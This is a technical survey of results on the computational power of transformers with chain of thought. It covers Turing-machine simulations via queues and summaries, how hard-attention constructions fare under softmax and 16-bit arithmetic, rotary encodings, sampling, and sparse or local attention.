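Li and colleagues show that with polynomial width and logarithmic precision, a transformer can compute any TC0 function of the text so far at each token, rather than just one gate. For every fixed k, a polynomial-width network with nᵏ reasoning tokens solves strictly more problems than a logarithmic-width network with the same number of tokens. The advantage disappears if the chain can have any polynomial length, because the narrower network can then write out all the gates.

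### Using the context window as a queue

Li and Wang simulate a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue instead of a tape. In their version, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds a symbol to the back at each step.

A queue can store a tape by starting with the cell under the head and wrapping around at the end. Suppose the tape is a b c d and the head is on b, so the queue is b c d a. To write x and move right, the machine removes b and appends x, leaving c d a x. To write x and move left, it must also move c and d to the back, which gives a x c d. On a tape of s cells, a left move therefore takes nearly s tokens, compared with one for a right move.

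The last s tokens of the text serve as the queue, and each token contains a symbol and a state. The transformer has one layer and one attention head. To produce the next token, the head fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, while the state comes from the current token. A feedforward network looks up the transition, and the output layer writes the new symbol and state. As the new token enters the window, the oldest one drops out.

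All position information comes from a relative encoding, which depends only on the distance between two tokens. It adds 2 to one entry of the oldest token in the window, 1 to the same entry of the current token, and 0 to every other token's. Attention selects the token with the largest value. While the text is shorter than s tokens, no token receives a 2, so attention selects the current one. The feedforward network detects this and writes blanks until the queue reaches its full length.

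The encoding depends on s, so someone has to set a memory limit in advance. Li and Wang treat the encoding as part of the architecture and count only the learned parameters towards the model's size. This is reasonable for a rule that only marks the two ends of the window, but it means "constant bit-size" describes the learned parameters, not the whole system.

Conversely, a Turing machine can store the last s tokens and recompute each forward pass in O(s) space. Constant-size transformers with a window of O(s(n)) tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in SPACE(s(n)), for s(n) ≥ n. With a polynomial window they solve exactly PSPACE, whereas polynomially many reasoning tokens give only P. The classes differ because a short window still allows a very long chain, just as a 100-bit memory can pass through 2^100 states before it repeats one.

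One such network can also simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program that the prompt describes. Li and Wang suggest that it could therefore run Levin's universal search, a method that solves search problems as fast as the best algorithm up to a constant factor. They suggest that this amounts to a form of general reasoning ability. But any programmable computer with enough memory can run the same search, so little in their argument is specific to transformers.

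### Saving tokens with several queues

A left move is slow with one queue because the machine has to rotate the entire tape. Li and Wang's later construction represents each tape as two stacks, one for each side of the head. Moving the head means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other.

The construction spreads each stack over k levels of queues. Their lengths are about B, B² and so on up to Bᵏ, where B = s^(1/k), and the top of the stack is in the shortest queues. With a million cells and three levels, B is 100:

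- An ordinary move only has to rotate the shortest queues, which takes about 100 tokens.
- When level 1 fills up or becomes empty, the machine transfers a block to or from level 2. This takes about 10,000 tokens but happens at most about once in 100 moves.
- A transfer to or from level 3 takes about a million tokens but happens at most about once in 10,000 moves.

Each level adds about 100 tokens per move on average. Ignoring constant factors, a move takes a few hundred tokens instead of up to a million. More levels reduce this number further, and the exponent c in the table is 1/k.

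Each queue needs its own attention head, which always attends to a token at the same distance. The time to produce a token is therefore constant, however long the window is. Each tape needs six queues per level, so a machine with two tapes and three levels needs 36 heads across all layers.

The vocabulary doesn't grow with the input, but it is very large because each token contains one symbol for every queue. With 36 queues and only four symbols per queue, there are 4^36 possible tokens, or about 5 × 10^21. Li and Wang note that with 6,000 heads, B would be only 2 for any memory of up to 2^500 cells. By the same count, that network would need a vocabulary of at least 2^6000 tokens.

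### Moving steps from the text into loops

Zhou and Lu run one block of layers L times for each token, and each run carries out one step of the queue machine. Only every L-th step appears in the text, so the chain of thought is L times shorter.

Zhou and Lu's network must find the symbol at the front of a queue, but each run of the block can read only what the same run stored for earlier tokens. If the runs are numbered from 0, run l of token i handles step Li + l. With L = 3, token 5 handles steps 15, 16 and 17. In a queue of length 7, the front symbol at step 16 entered the queue at step 10. Run 1 of token 3 handled step 10, so run 1 of token 5, which handles step 16, can read the symbol. This works whenever the queue's length leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by L, and Zhou and Lu give every queue such a length.

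The window also becomes L times shorter. This saves no memory, because the network stores L entries for each token instead of one, and no computation, because the total number of block runs stays the same. It only shortens the visible text. Zhou and Lu conjecture that the length of a model's chain of thought therefore need not reflect how much sequential computation the model does, but they have no experiments on this.

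L cannot grow faster than s^(1/k), so the number of tokens per machine step cannot fall below a constant. Zhou and Lu assume that the construction begins with the input already in the stored entries, spread over all L runs. They don't count the work needed to load the input or prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would load it correctly.

### Finding the latest write by binary search

Brösamle and Eckstein allow only the values −1, 0 and 1 between layers, so the network cannot use fractions to track the tape heads and instead writes their positions in the chain of thought. It writes one token for each machine step and, after every r steps, writes all the head positions in binary, where r is the number of bits in a position. Each of these records adds r + 2 tokens, including two markers, so the chain is about twice as long. To locate a head later, the network copies its last recorded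 position and adds the moves made since then, one layer at a time.

The network then needs the latest token that wrote to the cell under the head. Adding a small bonus for recent tokens would again require fine fractions, so it finds the token's position one binary digit at a time. Suppose the text has up to 16 tokens and the matches are at positions 3 and 6:

| Layer | Range searched | Is there a match? | Digits found so far |
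| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 to 15 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | Yes | 01 |
| 3 | 6 to 7 | Yes | 011 |
| 4 | 7 | No | 0110 |

The digits 0110 stand for position 6, and another attention head copies the symbol from there.

To test a range, attention compares the binary digits of the cell and the position. A match in the range scores one point more than the token at the start of the text, and every other token scores at least one point less than the start token. Attention therefore returns 1 if there is a match and the 0 stored at the start otherwise. This one-point margin, measured before the usual division by the square root of the key's dimension, is the same at every length, which makes the construction easier to convert to softmax than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

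With saturated attention, the network has 5r/2 + 8 layers. Simulating a machine that runs for up to a million steps on inputs of up to a million symbols requires r = 24, and therefore 68 layers. Each fourfold increase in these limits adds about five layers. Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether the model has to grow logarithmically.

In 2022, Wei, Chen and Ma used the same binary search in an encoder-decoder. Their network passed its final vector directly to the next step instead of generating a token. This made the head positions easier to carry forward, but the intermediate results were no longer text.

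### Replacing old tokens with a summary

A Turing machine can run for a million steps on a tape of a thousand cells. An ordinary chain of thought records all million steps, although the machine's current configuration is enough to continue the simulation. In summarised chain of thought, the network occasionally writes a summary between two markers. The surrounding program then deletes everything except the summary, and the network continues from there.

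In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the summary contains the tape contents, the state and the head positions, so its length is proportional to the memory in use. Its timing matters:

- A summary after every step would take about a billion tokens in this example.
- With no summaries, the window would have to hold more than a million tokens.
- A summary after every thousand steps or so adds about a million tokens in total, and the window holds only a few thousand.

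The network therefore simulates a number of steps proportional to the length of the last summary before it writes a new one. This keeps the total number of tokens proportional to T and the window proportional to s.

Position numbers restart after each summary, so they need about log s bits instead of log T. The network's depth and width therefore depend on the machine's memory, not its running time. The designer still has to choose a memory limit in advance, but the window adapts to the memory each input requires. In Li and Wang's queue constructions, the window is always as large as the limit.

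Yang, Srebro and colleagues introduced a more general method in *PENCIL* (2025). Their network can mark a finished part of a computation and its result, and the program then deletes the working and keeps the result, much as a function returns only its output. Summaries are a special case, for which they had already proved that a network of constant depth and width with saturated attention can work with a window of size O(s) and a constant number of tokens per machine step.

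Published comparisons disagree about the precision that *PENCIL* needs. Brösamle and Eckstein list it as O(log s), whereas Li and Wang list it as O(log T). O(log s) seems more plausible if positions are counted within the shortened text, because the network then has to distinguish only about s positions.

As with queues, deleting old tokens allows an exponentially long chain within a polynomial window, so the network can solve everything in PSPACE.

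Practical versions differ in what they keep. InftyThink (Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original question along with each summary. The Markovian Thinker (Aghajohari and colleagues, 2026) works in chunks and carries over the question and the last part of the previous chunk, without explicit summaries. Its chunks have a fixed maximum size, so its window cannot adapt to the problem.

No construction in the table combines a network of constant size, a window of size s and a constant number of tokens per step. Constructions that use summaries have the window of size s and the constant number of tokens per step, but their network grows slowly. Constructions that use queues keep the network fixed but need more tokens per step. Li and Wang leave open whether a construction that uses queues can need only a constant number.

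### Counting instead of looking up

Jiang and colleagues avoid lookups by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters instead of a tape. At each step it checks which counters are zero, changes state, and adds a fixed number to each counter or subtracts one from it. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

Each generated token encodes the transition the machine has just made. A counter's value is the sum of its changes, so an attention head that averages over the text returns this value divided by the number of tokens. If 20 tokens include eight additions of 1 and seven subtractions of 1, the average is 1/20. After one more subtraction it is 0/21, and the feedforward network detects that the counter is zero. Softmax can compute this average without approximating saturated attention, because all the scores are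 equal.

The simulation is slow because it stores the tape in counters. The machine can treat the tape contents 1 0 1 1 as a binary number (11 in decimal), but adding a cell at the end means doubling that number. A counter machine doubles a number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one counter and adding 2 to another until the first is empty. For a tape of 50 cells, this can take about 2^50, or 10^15, tokens. The network also needs about T bits of precision, because it has to distinguish 0 from 1/N in a text whose length N is exponential in T.

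Counting also loses much of the order of the input. Without position encodings, these networks can carry out any computation on inputs that repeat a single letter or consist of blocks of different letters in a fixed order. But Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes, even with a chain of thought. They therefore add a relative position encoding, which raises the attention scores for certain pairs of positions. With it, the network can convert any input into a number stored in a counter. Unlike Li and Wang's encoding, this one doesn't depend on a memory limit or on the task.

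The weights are the same at every length, but the network multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length. Its feedforward layers also use a step function, which standard layers can only approximate. Under these assumptions, Jiang and colleagues obtain a guarantee that an idealised training procedure that favours simple networks will find one that works at every length, once its training inputs are long enough. The other constructions have no such guarantee about learning.

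## The constructions under softmax attention and 16-bit arithmetic

Most simulations of Turing machines assume saturated attention and as many bits as the proof needs, but deployed models use softmax and usually store their numbers in 16 bits. In bfloat16, Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation already fails to distinguish cells 6 and 7 of the tape. Softmax can approximate the simulation's attention only with weights that grow quickly with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction avoids both problems but needs a deeper network.

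### The gap between neighbouring cells

Merrill and Sabharwal's network finds the symbol under the tape head by comparing layer-norm hashes, which are unit vectors that encode cell numbers. Two hashes of the same cell have a dot product of 1. For cells k and k − 1, the dot product is

(k(k − 1) + 1) / √P, where P = (k² + 1)((k − 1)² + 1).

Multiplying out the brackets gives P = (k(k − 1) + 1)² + 1, so the square of the dot product is 1 − 1/P. Since √(1 − y) is at most 1 − y/2, the dot product is at most 1 − 1/(2P). For k ≥ 2, P is at most k⁴, so the gap is at least 1/(2k⁴). For large k, the gap is only slightly larger than this bound.

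The fourth power comes from the angle between neighbouring hashes. The hash of k is a unit vector that encodes the direction of the point (k, 1), and the directions for k and k − 1 differ by an angle of about 1/k². The dot product of the two hashes is the cosine of this angle. For a small angle θ the cosine is about 1 − θ²/2, so the dot product is about 1 − 1/(2k⁴).

Telling 1 from 1 − 1/(2k⁴) takes about log₂(2k⁴) = 4 log₂ k + 1 binary digits. That is 12 digits for cell 7, 41 for cell 1,000 and 81 for cell 1,000,000. Logarithmic precision provides enough digits for every k, but a fixed number format has too few once k is large enough.

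### Cell 7 in bfloat16

Bfloat16 has eight significant bits, so its values between ½ and 1 are 1/256 apart. The last two entries of a hash are the negatives of the first two, which leaves two numbers to round for each cell:

| Cell | Exact entries | Entries in bfloat16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.69749 and 0.11625 | 0.69921875 and 0.11621094 |
| 7 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.69921875 and 0.10009766 |

The score is twice the sum of the two products:

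- Cell 7 with itself: 2 × (0.69921875² + 0.10009766²) ≈ 0.9979
- Cell 7 with cell 6: 2 × (0.69921875² + 0.10009766 × 0.11621094) ≈ 1.0011

A dot product increases with the size of the entries as well as with how well they match. Exact hashes all have length 1, so only the match matters. After rounding, the two cells have the same first entry, and cell 6 gets the higher score because its second entry is larger. Calculating the scores more accurately would not help, because rounding the entries has already removed the information.

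A machine that returns to cell 7 would therefore read the symbol from cell 6. The penalty for older writes is always below 0.0008, too small to offset a difference of 0.0032. The test for unwritten cells would also miss the error if it compared only the first entries of the two hashes.

Rounding can also give one cell two hashes. The network computes the hash of cell 7 from the fractions 7/20 and 1/20 at token 20, and from 7/50 and 1/50 at token 50. If it rounds these fractions to bfloat16 before normalising them, the hash's second entry becomes 0.1001 at token 20 and 0.1006 at token 50. This changes the scores by about 0.0001, far more than the penalties meant to pick out the latest write.

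*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* reports, for each of four formats, the first cell that loses to its lower neighbour. The table compares these cells with the estimate that a format with p significant bits should start to fail when the gap 1/(2k⁴) shrinks to about 2^(−p), at k = 2^((p−1)/4). The bit counts come from *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026), and p is the number of mantissa bits plus one for the leading 1, which is not stored.

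| Format | Mantissa bits | Exponent bits | Estimated limit | First failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| float16 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| float32 | 23 | 8 | 54 | 61 |
| float64 | 52 | 11 | 8,192 | 7,875 |

The estimate is close for the longer formats. It also shows that the hash needs a lot of precision, since doubling the usable length of the tape takes four more bits. This does not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which lets precision grow with the length of the text, but their construction cannot explain how a 16-bit model could keep track of even a short tape.

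### Replacing saturated attention with softmax

Suppose the best score in a text of n tokens exceeds every lower score by at least β. Softmax gives each lower-scoring token a weight of at most e^(−β), so together these tokens get at most n · e^(−β). The top-scoring tokens lose the same amount. The absolute differences between the softmax weights and the saturated weights therefore add up to at most

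2n · e^(−β).

To keep this below ¼ for 10,000 tokens, β must be at least ln(80,000), or about 11.3. The hashes of cells 999 and 1,000 differ by only 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the network has to multiply its scores by about 2 × 10¹³. It could multiply the queries and the keys by nearly five million each, but float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504. Selecting the latest of several writes to the same cell can require a factor of more than 10²¹ near token 10,000, because the penalties of two successive writes can be so close.

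*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the gap is 1/nᵏ and the token vectors grow at most polynomially, multiplying the scores by about nᵏ log n is enough for softmax to approximate a network with saturated attention. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth, because a larger factor also magnifies errors from the layers below.

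They trace the difficulty to a lemma that Hahn proved in 2020. It applies to softmax networks with the same weights at every length, bounded position vectors, and feedforward steps that can magnify small differences only by a bounded factor. In such a network, changing one input token changes each output by at most a constant times 1/n, where n is the input length. With saturated attention, the change can stay the same size at every length. In Chiang and Cholak's softmax transformer for PARITY, for example, the difference between the outputs for "accept" and "reject" shrinks towards zero as the input grows. A later component that needs a clear 0 or 1 couldn't use such an output.

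A designer can get around the lemma in four ways:

- multiply the scores by a factor that depends on length;
- let the position vectors grow;
- round the intermediate results;
- use layer normalisation, which can magnify tiny differences.

The required factor depends on the algorithm. For the temporal operator "since", attention must find the latest token that meets a condition. Yang and colleagues add a large bonus to the score of every token that meets the condition and raise the scores by 3 from each token to the next. Softmax then has an error of at most 4e⁻³, or about 0.20, and a feedforward network can still recover the exact 0 or 1. This requires a factor proportional to n instead of n⁴ or n⁵. With suitable position vectors, softmax can therefore recognise all the star-free languages that unique hard attention recognises.

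Rounding can remove the unwanted weights completely, as both Svete and colleagues and Li and colleagues show for fixed-point numbers. The weights then depend on the number format, so Li and colleagues' network can fail if its precision is too high, as Brösamle and Eckstein point out. In the three-bit example, the unwanted weight of 0.22 rounds to zero, but in a finer format the same network would keep it and mix in the wrong token.

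### Entries of −1, 0 and 1

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid shrinking gaps by allowing only −1, 0 and 1 in the vectors passed between layers. They write a position as a list of binary digits, with −1 in place of 0. With four digits, least significant first, position 6 is (−1, 1, 1, −1) and position 7 is (1, 1, 1, −1). The dot product of position 7 with itself is 4, and with position 6 it is 2.

Each digit that differs lowers the dot product by 2, however large the numbers are. For positions 999,998 and 999,999, written with 20 binary digits, the two dot products are 20 and 18. Other attention heads in the construction have smaller gaps, but every dot product is a whole number, so the gap is always at least 1. The usual division by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, reduces this minimum to 1/√dₖ. Since dₖ grows like log N, the minimum shrinks only like 1/√(log N).

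Averaging could produce fractions even from such vectors. The construction prevents this by ensuring that tokens tied for the highest score have the same value vector. Their average then equals that shared vector, so each head would give the same output if it attended to only one of them.

To convert the network to softmax, Brösamle and Eckstein multiply the query and key matrices by a constant c, which multiplies every score by c². Their theorem requires

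c ≥ dₖ^(1/4) · √(ln(96N)).

For N = 65,536 and dₖ = 128, c is about 13.3, and for a trillion tokens it is about 20. The network's depth, width and weights still grow with the logarithm of N, so Hahn's lemma does not apply to it.

### Removing the error after each attention step

Even with a suitable c, softmax returns values like 0.9 or −0.2 instead of 1 and 0. Brösamle and Eckstein correct them with a feedforward network that applies the following function to each entry x, where [z] means max(0, z):

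f(x) = [−x] − [x] + 2[x − ¼] − 2[x − ¾] − 2[−x − ¼] + 2[−x − ¾].

The layer adds f(x) to x. For x = 0.9, f(x) = −0.9 + 1.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the sum is exactly 1. For x = −0.2, f(x) = 0.2, and the sum is 0. In general, the network restores the right value if the error is at most ¼.

This allowance is split equally between two sources of error. The first is the weight that softmax gives to the wrong tokens. After the intermediate rounding steps, it contributes at most 12N · e^(−β), which the condition on c keeps below ⅛. The second is the rounding of attention weights such as ⅓. A larger c doesn't reduce this error, but four mantissa bits are enough to keep it below ⅛.

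The correction uses the feedforward step of its layer, so the original feedforward step needs a second layer, which doubles the depth. Every attention step then starts from exact values, so errors don't build up.

A small network can do this only because each entry has three possible correct values. Yang and colleagues prove that a feedforward network with ℓ layers of width m can round numbers to p bits only if (2m)^ℓ is at least 2ᵖ. For p = 20 and two layers, the width must be at least 512. If p grows like log N and the depth is constant, the width must grow like a power of N. Merrill and Sabharwal's hashes contain numbers with on the order of log N bits, so no feedforward network of fixed size could round them correctly for all N.

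Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into transformers, and tested it on 10,000 random pairs of machines and inputs. They skipped 70–80% of the pairs because the machine didn't halt or left blanks in its output. The tests covered the version with saturated attention, so only the proof supports the conversion to softmax with rounding.

### A network the size of GPT-3

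Brösamle and Eckstein apply these formulas to a network with GPT-3's dimensions: 96 layers, a width of 12,288, 128 entries per key and 49,152 hidden units in each feedforward step. In one case the network rounds everything except the attention weights, and in the other it rounds those too.

| | Exact attention weights | Rounded attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary digits per position | 32 | 16 |
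| Longest context | About 4.3 billion tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Guaranteed machine steps | About half a billion | About 8,000 |
| Scaling factor c | About 230 | About 13.3 |

The network with saturated attention has 5r/2 + 8 layers and 4r − 1 entries per key, where r is the number of digits per position. With exact weights, the key size limits r to 32. Rounded weights double the depth, which leaves room for only 48 of the original layers and limits r to 16. The factor of 230 follows from the paper's formula for networks without the correction step, because that formula must allow for errors that grow at every layer.

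The feedforward step limits the size of the machine because it uses one hidden unit per row of the transition table. A machine with 49 states, three tapes and ten symbols has 49,000 rows and only just fits.

These figures are lower limits, since Brösamle and Eckstein did not try to make the construction compact. For example, some layers could probably perform both their original computation and the correction.

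The proof requires the format to store 1/N with all its significant bits. The smallest such number in bfloat16 is 2^(−126), so the format is adequate for up to 2^126 tokens, or about 10^38, and is not what limits the context to 65,536. Float16 has more mantissa bits but fewer exponent bits, so the proof covers it only up to 16,384 tokens. This construction therefore works better in bfloat16, unlike the hash, which is more accurate in float16.

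For the other stored numbers, one mantissa bit and three exponent bits are enough, as long as the format contains a suitable c. An 8-bit format with three mantissa bits meets these conditions but has one mantissa bit too few for the attention weights.

Brösamle and Eckstein chose their rounding points to match common practice. Graphics processors usually multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and they don't round the scores to 16 bits before softmax. The analysis ignores errors in the 32-bit sums and in the exponentials. This is reasonable for 65,536 tokens but much less certain for 10^38, because a 32-bit count stops growing long before it reaches that number. The larger figure therefore describes the range of the number format rather than a context length that real hardware could handle.

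### Rotary position encodings

Most current language models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), and they rarely add binary position vectors to their tokens. RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair is (1, 0) before rotation in both the query at position i and the key at position j, it adds cos(ω(i − j)) to their dot product, where ω is the angle per token, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Different pairs use different values of ω.

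Brösamle and Eckstein show that a network can recover the binary digits of its positions from these rotations. Numbering the tokens from 0, it first finds out which positions are even:

1. One head uses ω = π, so tokens an even distance apart get a score of 1 and the others get −1. The first token gets an extra point.
2. At an even position, the first token scores 2 and wins. At an odd position it scores 0, and the odd positions win with 1.
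3. The value is 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere, so the head returns 1 exactly at the even positions.

Further layers use slower rotations to mark the multiples of 4, 8 and so on. To find the digit for 2ᵏ, a token looks up the latest multiple of 2ᵏ up to its own position. The digit is 0 if that number is also a multiple of 2^(k+1), and 1 otherwise. At position 6, for example, the latest multiple of 4 is 4, which is not a multiple of 8, so the digit for 4 is 1. The latest multiple of 2 is 6 itself, which is not a multiple of 4, so the digit for 2 is also 1. The last digit is 0 because 6 is even, so the binary form of 6 is 110.

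This adds r + 1 layers, and the correction steps then double the total depth. If no layers can be merged, a 96-layer network with rounded attention weights can handle only ten digits, or 1,024 tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein don't think real models use RoPE this way. They chose this method because it was simpler than redesigning the whole construction around distances.

RoPE also needs more precision, because its sines and cosines are not limited to −1, 0 and 1. Rounding them changes the scores, and the size of this change relative to the gap is proportional to dₖ · 2^(−m) for m mantissa bits. The number of mantissa bits must therefore grow like log dₖ, or log log N, still far slower than the hash requires. But for dₖ = 128 and bfloat16's seven mantissa bits, dₖ · 2^(−m) is 1. Brösamle and Eckstein only sketch this part of the proof and leave out the constants, so their claim that bfloat16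 is adequate does not extend to RoPE.

In practice, RoPE does have problems in bfloat16. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) finds that in long-context training, the format's rounding makes RoPE's effect depend on more than the distance between tokens. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that kept dropping the last digit of numbers it had to recall from long texts, for example giving 741811 instead of 7418118. The developers traced the fault to large position numbers in the RoPE calculation. Just above 65,536, consecutive bfloat16 values are 512 apart, so hundreds of neighbouring tokens get the same position number. Float32 represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. The developers fixed the fault by computing the rotations in float32 and leaving the rest of the model in bfloat16.

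## What the idealised model leaves out of deployed systems

Every deployed model has a maximum text length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A theorem about growing lengths doesn't establish what a model can or cannot do at any particular length, because it ignores constant factors and may apply only at lengths nobody uses. The idealised model also omits random sampling, kinds of attention that need less computation, and tools. Some of these features could let a real system do more than the theory allows, and others could make it do less.

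### Real sizes and growth rates

Identifying one position among a million tokens takes 20 bits. GPT-3 represents each token as a vector of 12,288 entries, which at 16 bits each is 196,608 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. GPT-3 also has 96 layers, nearly five times log₂ of a million, which is about 20.

These figures cannot show whether GPT-3 has "constant" or "logarithmic" depth, because a growth rate describes a series of models and GPT-3 is a single model. Its depth can be written as either the constant 96 or about 4.8 log₂ N for N = 1,000,000.

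A construction with known constants can be checked against the size of a real model. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any given regular language on strings of up to n tokens, provided that the precision and width also suffice. With 96 layers, that limit is about 4.2 million tokens. A 96-layer model therefore has enough depth to track five cups through a million swaps, even if TC0 ≠ NC1.

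The figures also weaken Merrill and Sabharwal's argument that logarithmic precision is realistic because a single vector cannot store a long text. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token takes about 16 bits, and the full window of 2,048 tokens would fit into a sixth of one vector. The argument is stronger for current windows, since a million tokens would need about 80 such vectors.

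Merrill and Sabharwal state most of these caveats themselves. The limits they prove apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and they say that transformers might easily solve the same problems on short ones. As inputs grow, fixed precision becomes more restrictive than logarithmic precision, but the constant may be so large that the theorem rules out nothing on short inputs. The limits also concern exact solutions and do not cover a decoder that rereads its own output.

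A limit on one particular model needs explicit numbers. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, obtain one by counting. Suppose a network cannot distinguish vectors closer than ε, and its vectors have d entries and lie within a radius r. It can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of m vectors. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ outputs of length n, so some outputs are unreachable once

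n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by optimising prompts of one to five vectors until a model reproduced a given text. The length of the longest text they could reproduce grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as predicted. The formula overestimated this length by a factor of 8 to 20, or 5 to 11 after they accounted for the region the vectors actually occupy and for some tokens being easier to produce than others. That is fairly accurate for a bound on real models, but the bound limits how many outputs a model can produce, not which problems it can solve.

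They also fine-tuned models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Their theory does not explain this well. In copying, the prompt grows with the output, so the formula does not rule out copying longer strings, and their separate bound for prompts of any length is exponential in d.

### Can transformers add?

In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) place transformers of constant depth and finite precision in "uniform TC0 or below". They then write that such networks cannot compute multi-digit addition, recognise nested formal languages or resolve long-range dependencies. These limits don't follow from that upper bound, which excludes only problems outside the class.

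Binary addition is in the smaller class AC0. A carry reaches a digit exactly when some lower pair of digits produces one (both are 1) and every pair in between passes it on (at least one is 1). A circuit can test every position where the carry could start in parallel with AND gates and combine the results with an OR gate. Checking balanced brackets is in TC0. A single attention head can fetch a token from any distance.

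Yuan and colleagues also say that finite-precision transformers cannot compute parity or majority. This is true for constant precision in a single pass, but they refer to threshold circuits, in which one gate computes majority. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) correctly distinguishes expressing parity from learning it. Some transformers can express parity, but trained ones struggle to learn it on long inputs.

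The theorem shows that if TC0 ≠ NC1, every network with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision that answers in a single pass will give a wrong answer for some sequence of shuffles of the five cups, at some length. The claim that "transformers cannot track state" leaves out all of these conditions. *Let Me Think!* (2025) is more careful and presents the TC0 bound only as evidence that transformers without a chain of thought cannot decide whether two points of a graph are connected.

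### Sampling tokens at random

Sampling could make a transformer more powerful by letting it run randomised algorithms. A network can simulate a fair coin toss by giving two tokens the same score. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that this works under nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. In 2024, Nowak, Svete and colleagues showed that transformers with a chain of thought can match the output distributions of probabilistic Turing machines, but they assumed unlimited precision and no prompt.

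Sampling probably adds little power on yes-or-no questions. A randomised Turing machine can closely imitate it, so a transformer that generates polynomially many tokens should be able to decide only problems in BPP, the randomised version of P, which most complexity theorists believe equals P.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) finds that sampled chain of thought has an advantage in approximate counting, such as estimating how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true. A randomised scheme for such a problem must come within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A sampled chain of thought can run such schemes. Xu and Sato prove that networks that reason by looping, and sample only their output tokens, cannot always match it, assuming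 that some of these counting problems have a randomised scheme but no deterministic one.

That assumption is doubtful. If randomness adds nothing to polynomial-time algorithms, even on problems that guarantee a gap between "yes" and "no" cases, the assumption is false and the proved advantage disappears. A deterministic algorithm could then find the approximate count by binary search, deciding at each step only whether the count is clearly above or clearly below some value. In Xu and Sato's experiments, however, sampled chains spread their answers more evenly over the valid colourings of a graph than looped networks did.

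Sampling can also make a system less reliable. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a chain of a million tokens is free of errors only 37% of the time. In addition, a softmax network with fixed weights becomes less decisive as the text grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* proves that in a network with L layers, changing one token other than the last changes the final scores by at most

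C · (ln N)^(L−1) / N,

where C depends only on the network. If that one token should reverse the answer, the two texts have almost the same scores, so for at least one of them the right token is hardly more likely than a wrong one. The proof assumes bounded attention scores, so it doesn't cover networks that scale their scores with length.

Voting over several runs can correct some of these errors. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time. Xu and Sato (2025) show in *To CoT or To Loop?* that voting lets even a weak sampled chain of thought solve their sampling problems. However, as Meyer and colleagues note, an output that greedy decoding cannot produce never has a probability above ½. If it did, each of its tokens would have a probability above ½, and greedy decoding would choose them all. So where greedy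 decoding fails, sampling can succeed more than half the time only if several different chains lead to the right answer.

### Sliding windows and sparse attention

Many models save computation by letting some layers attend only to recent tokens. If every layer is restricted to a window of k earlier tokens, the last vector in a network with L layers depends on at most the last kL + 1 tokens, so the network cannot check how a longer text begins. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that at fixed precision such networks recognise only languages in which membership depends on an ending of fixed length.

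At fixed precision, a transformer that mixes local and global attention can recognise more languages than one with global attention alone. A head with a window of one attends to the token directly before the current one, which adds the operator "at the previous position" to the past-only logic. The mixed network can then recognise "ends in b", "contains an a directly followed by a b" and repetitions of ab, none of which the past-only logic can express. It still cannot recognise brackets nested up to two deep.

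A local attention window of one position is the most expressive. With a window of two, a head can detect that a symbol occurred in one of the previous two positions, but not which one, unless the network has suitable position information. A window of one also gave the best results in Li and Cotterell's experiments, including on ordinary text. The proven gain in expressivity depends on low precision, because a global head with logarithmic precision can already find the previous position.

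Some constructions still work with sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews proofs that some patterns with only O(n) connections keep the transformer's ability to approximate functions on sequences, and that a fixed number of extra sparse layers can replace a full-attention layer. Li and Wang can simulate Turing machines with heads that attend only to tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps back.

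*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single layer of sparse attention needs more bits per token than full attention for one task. The sparse layer compresses blocks of B tokens and reads only a few blocks in full. The task is to decide, for each token, whether it and some earlier token add up to a multiple of a given number. The sparse layer needs on the order of B log n bits per token, while full attention needs only three entries of about log n bits. The paper does not prove such a gap for several sparse layers.

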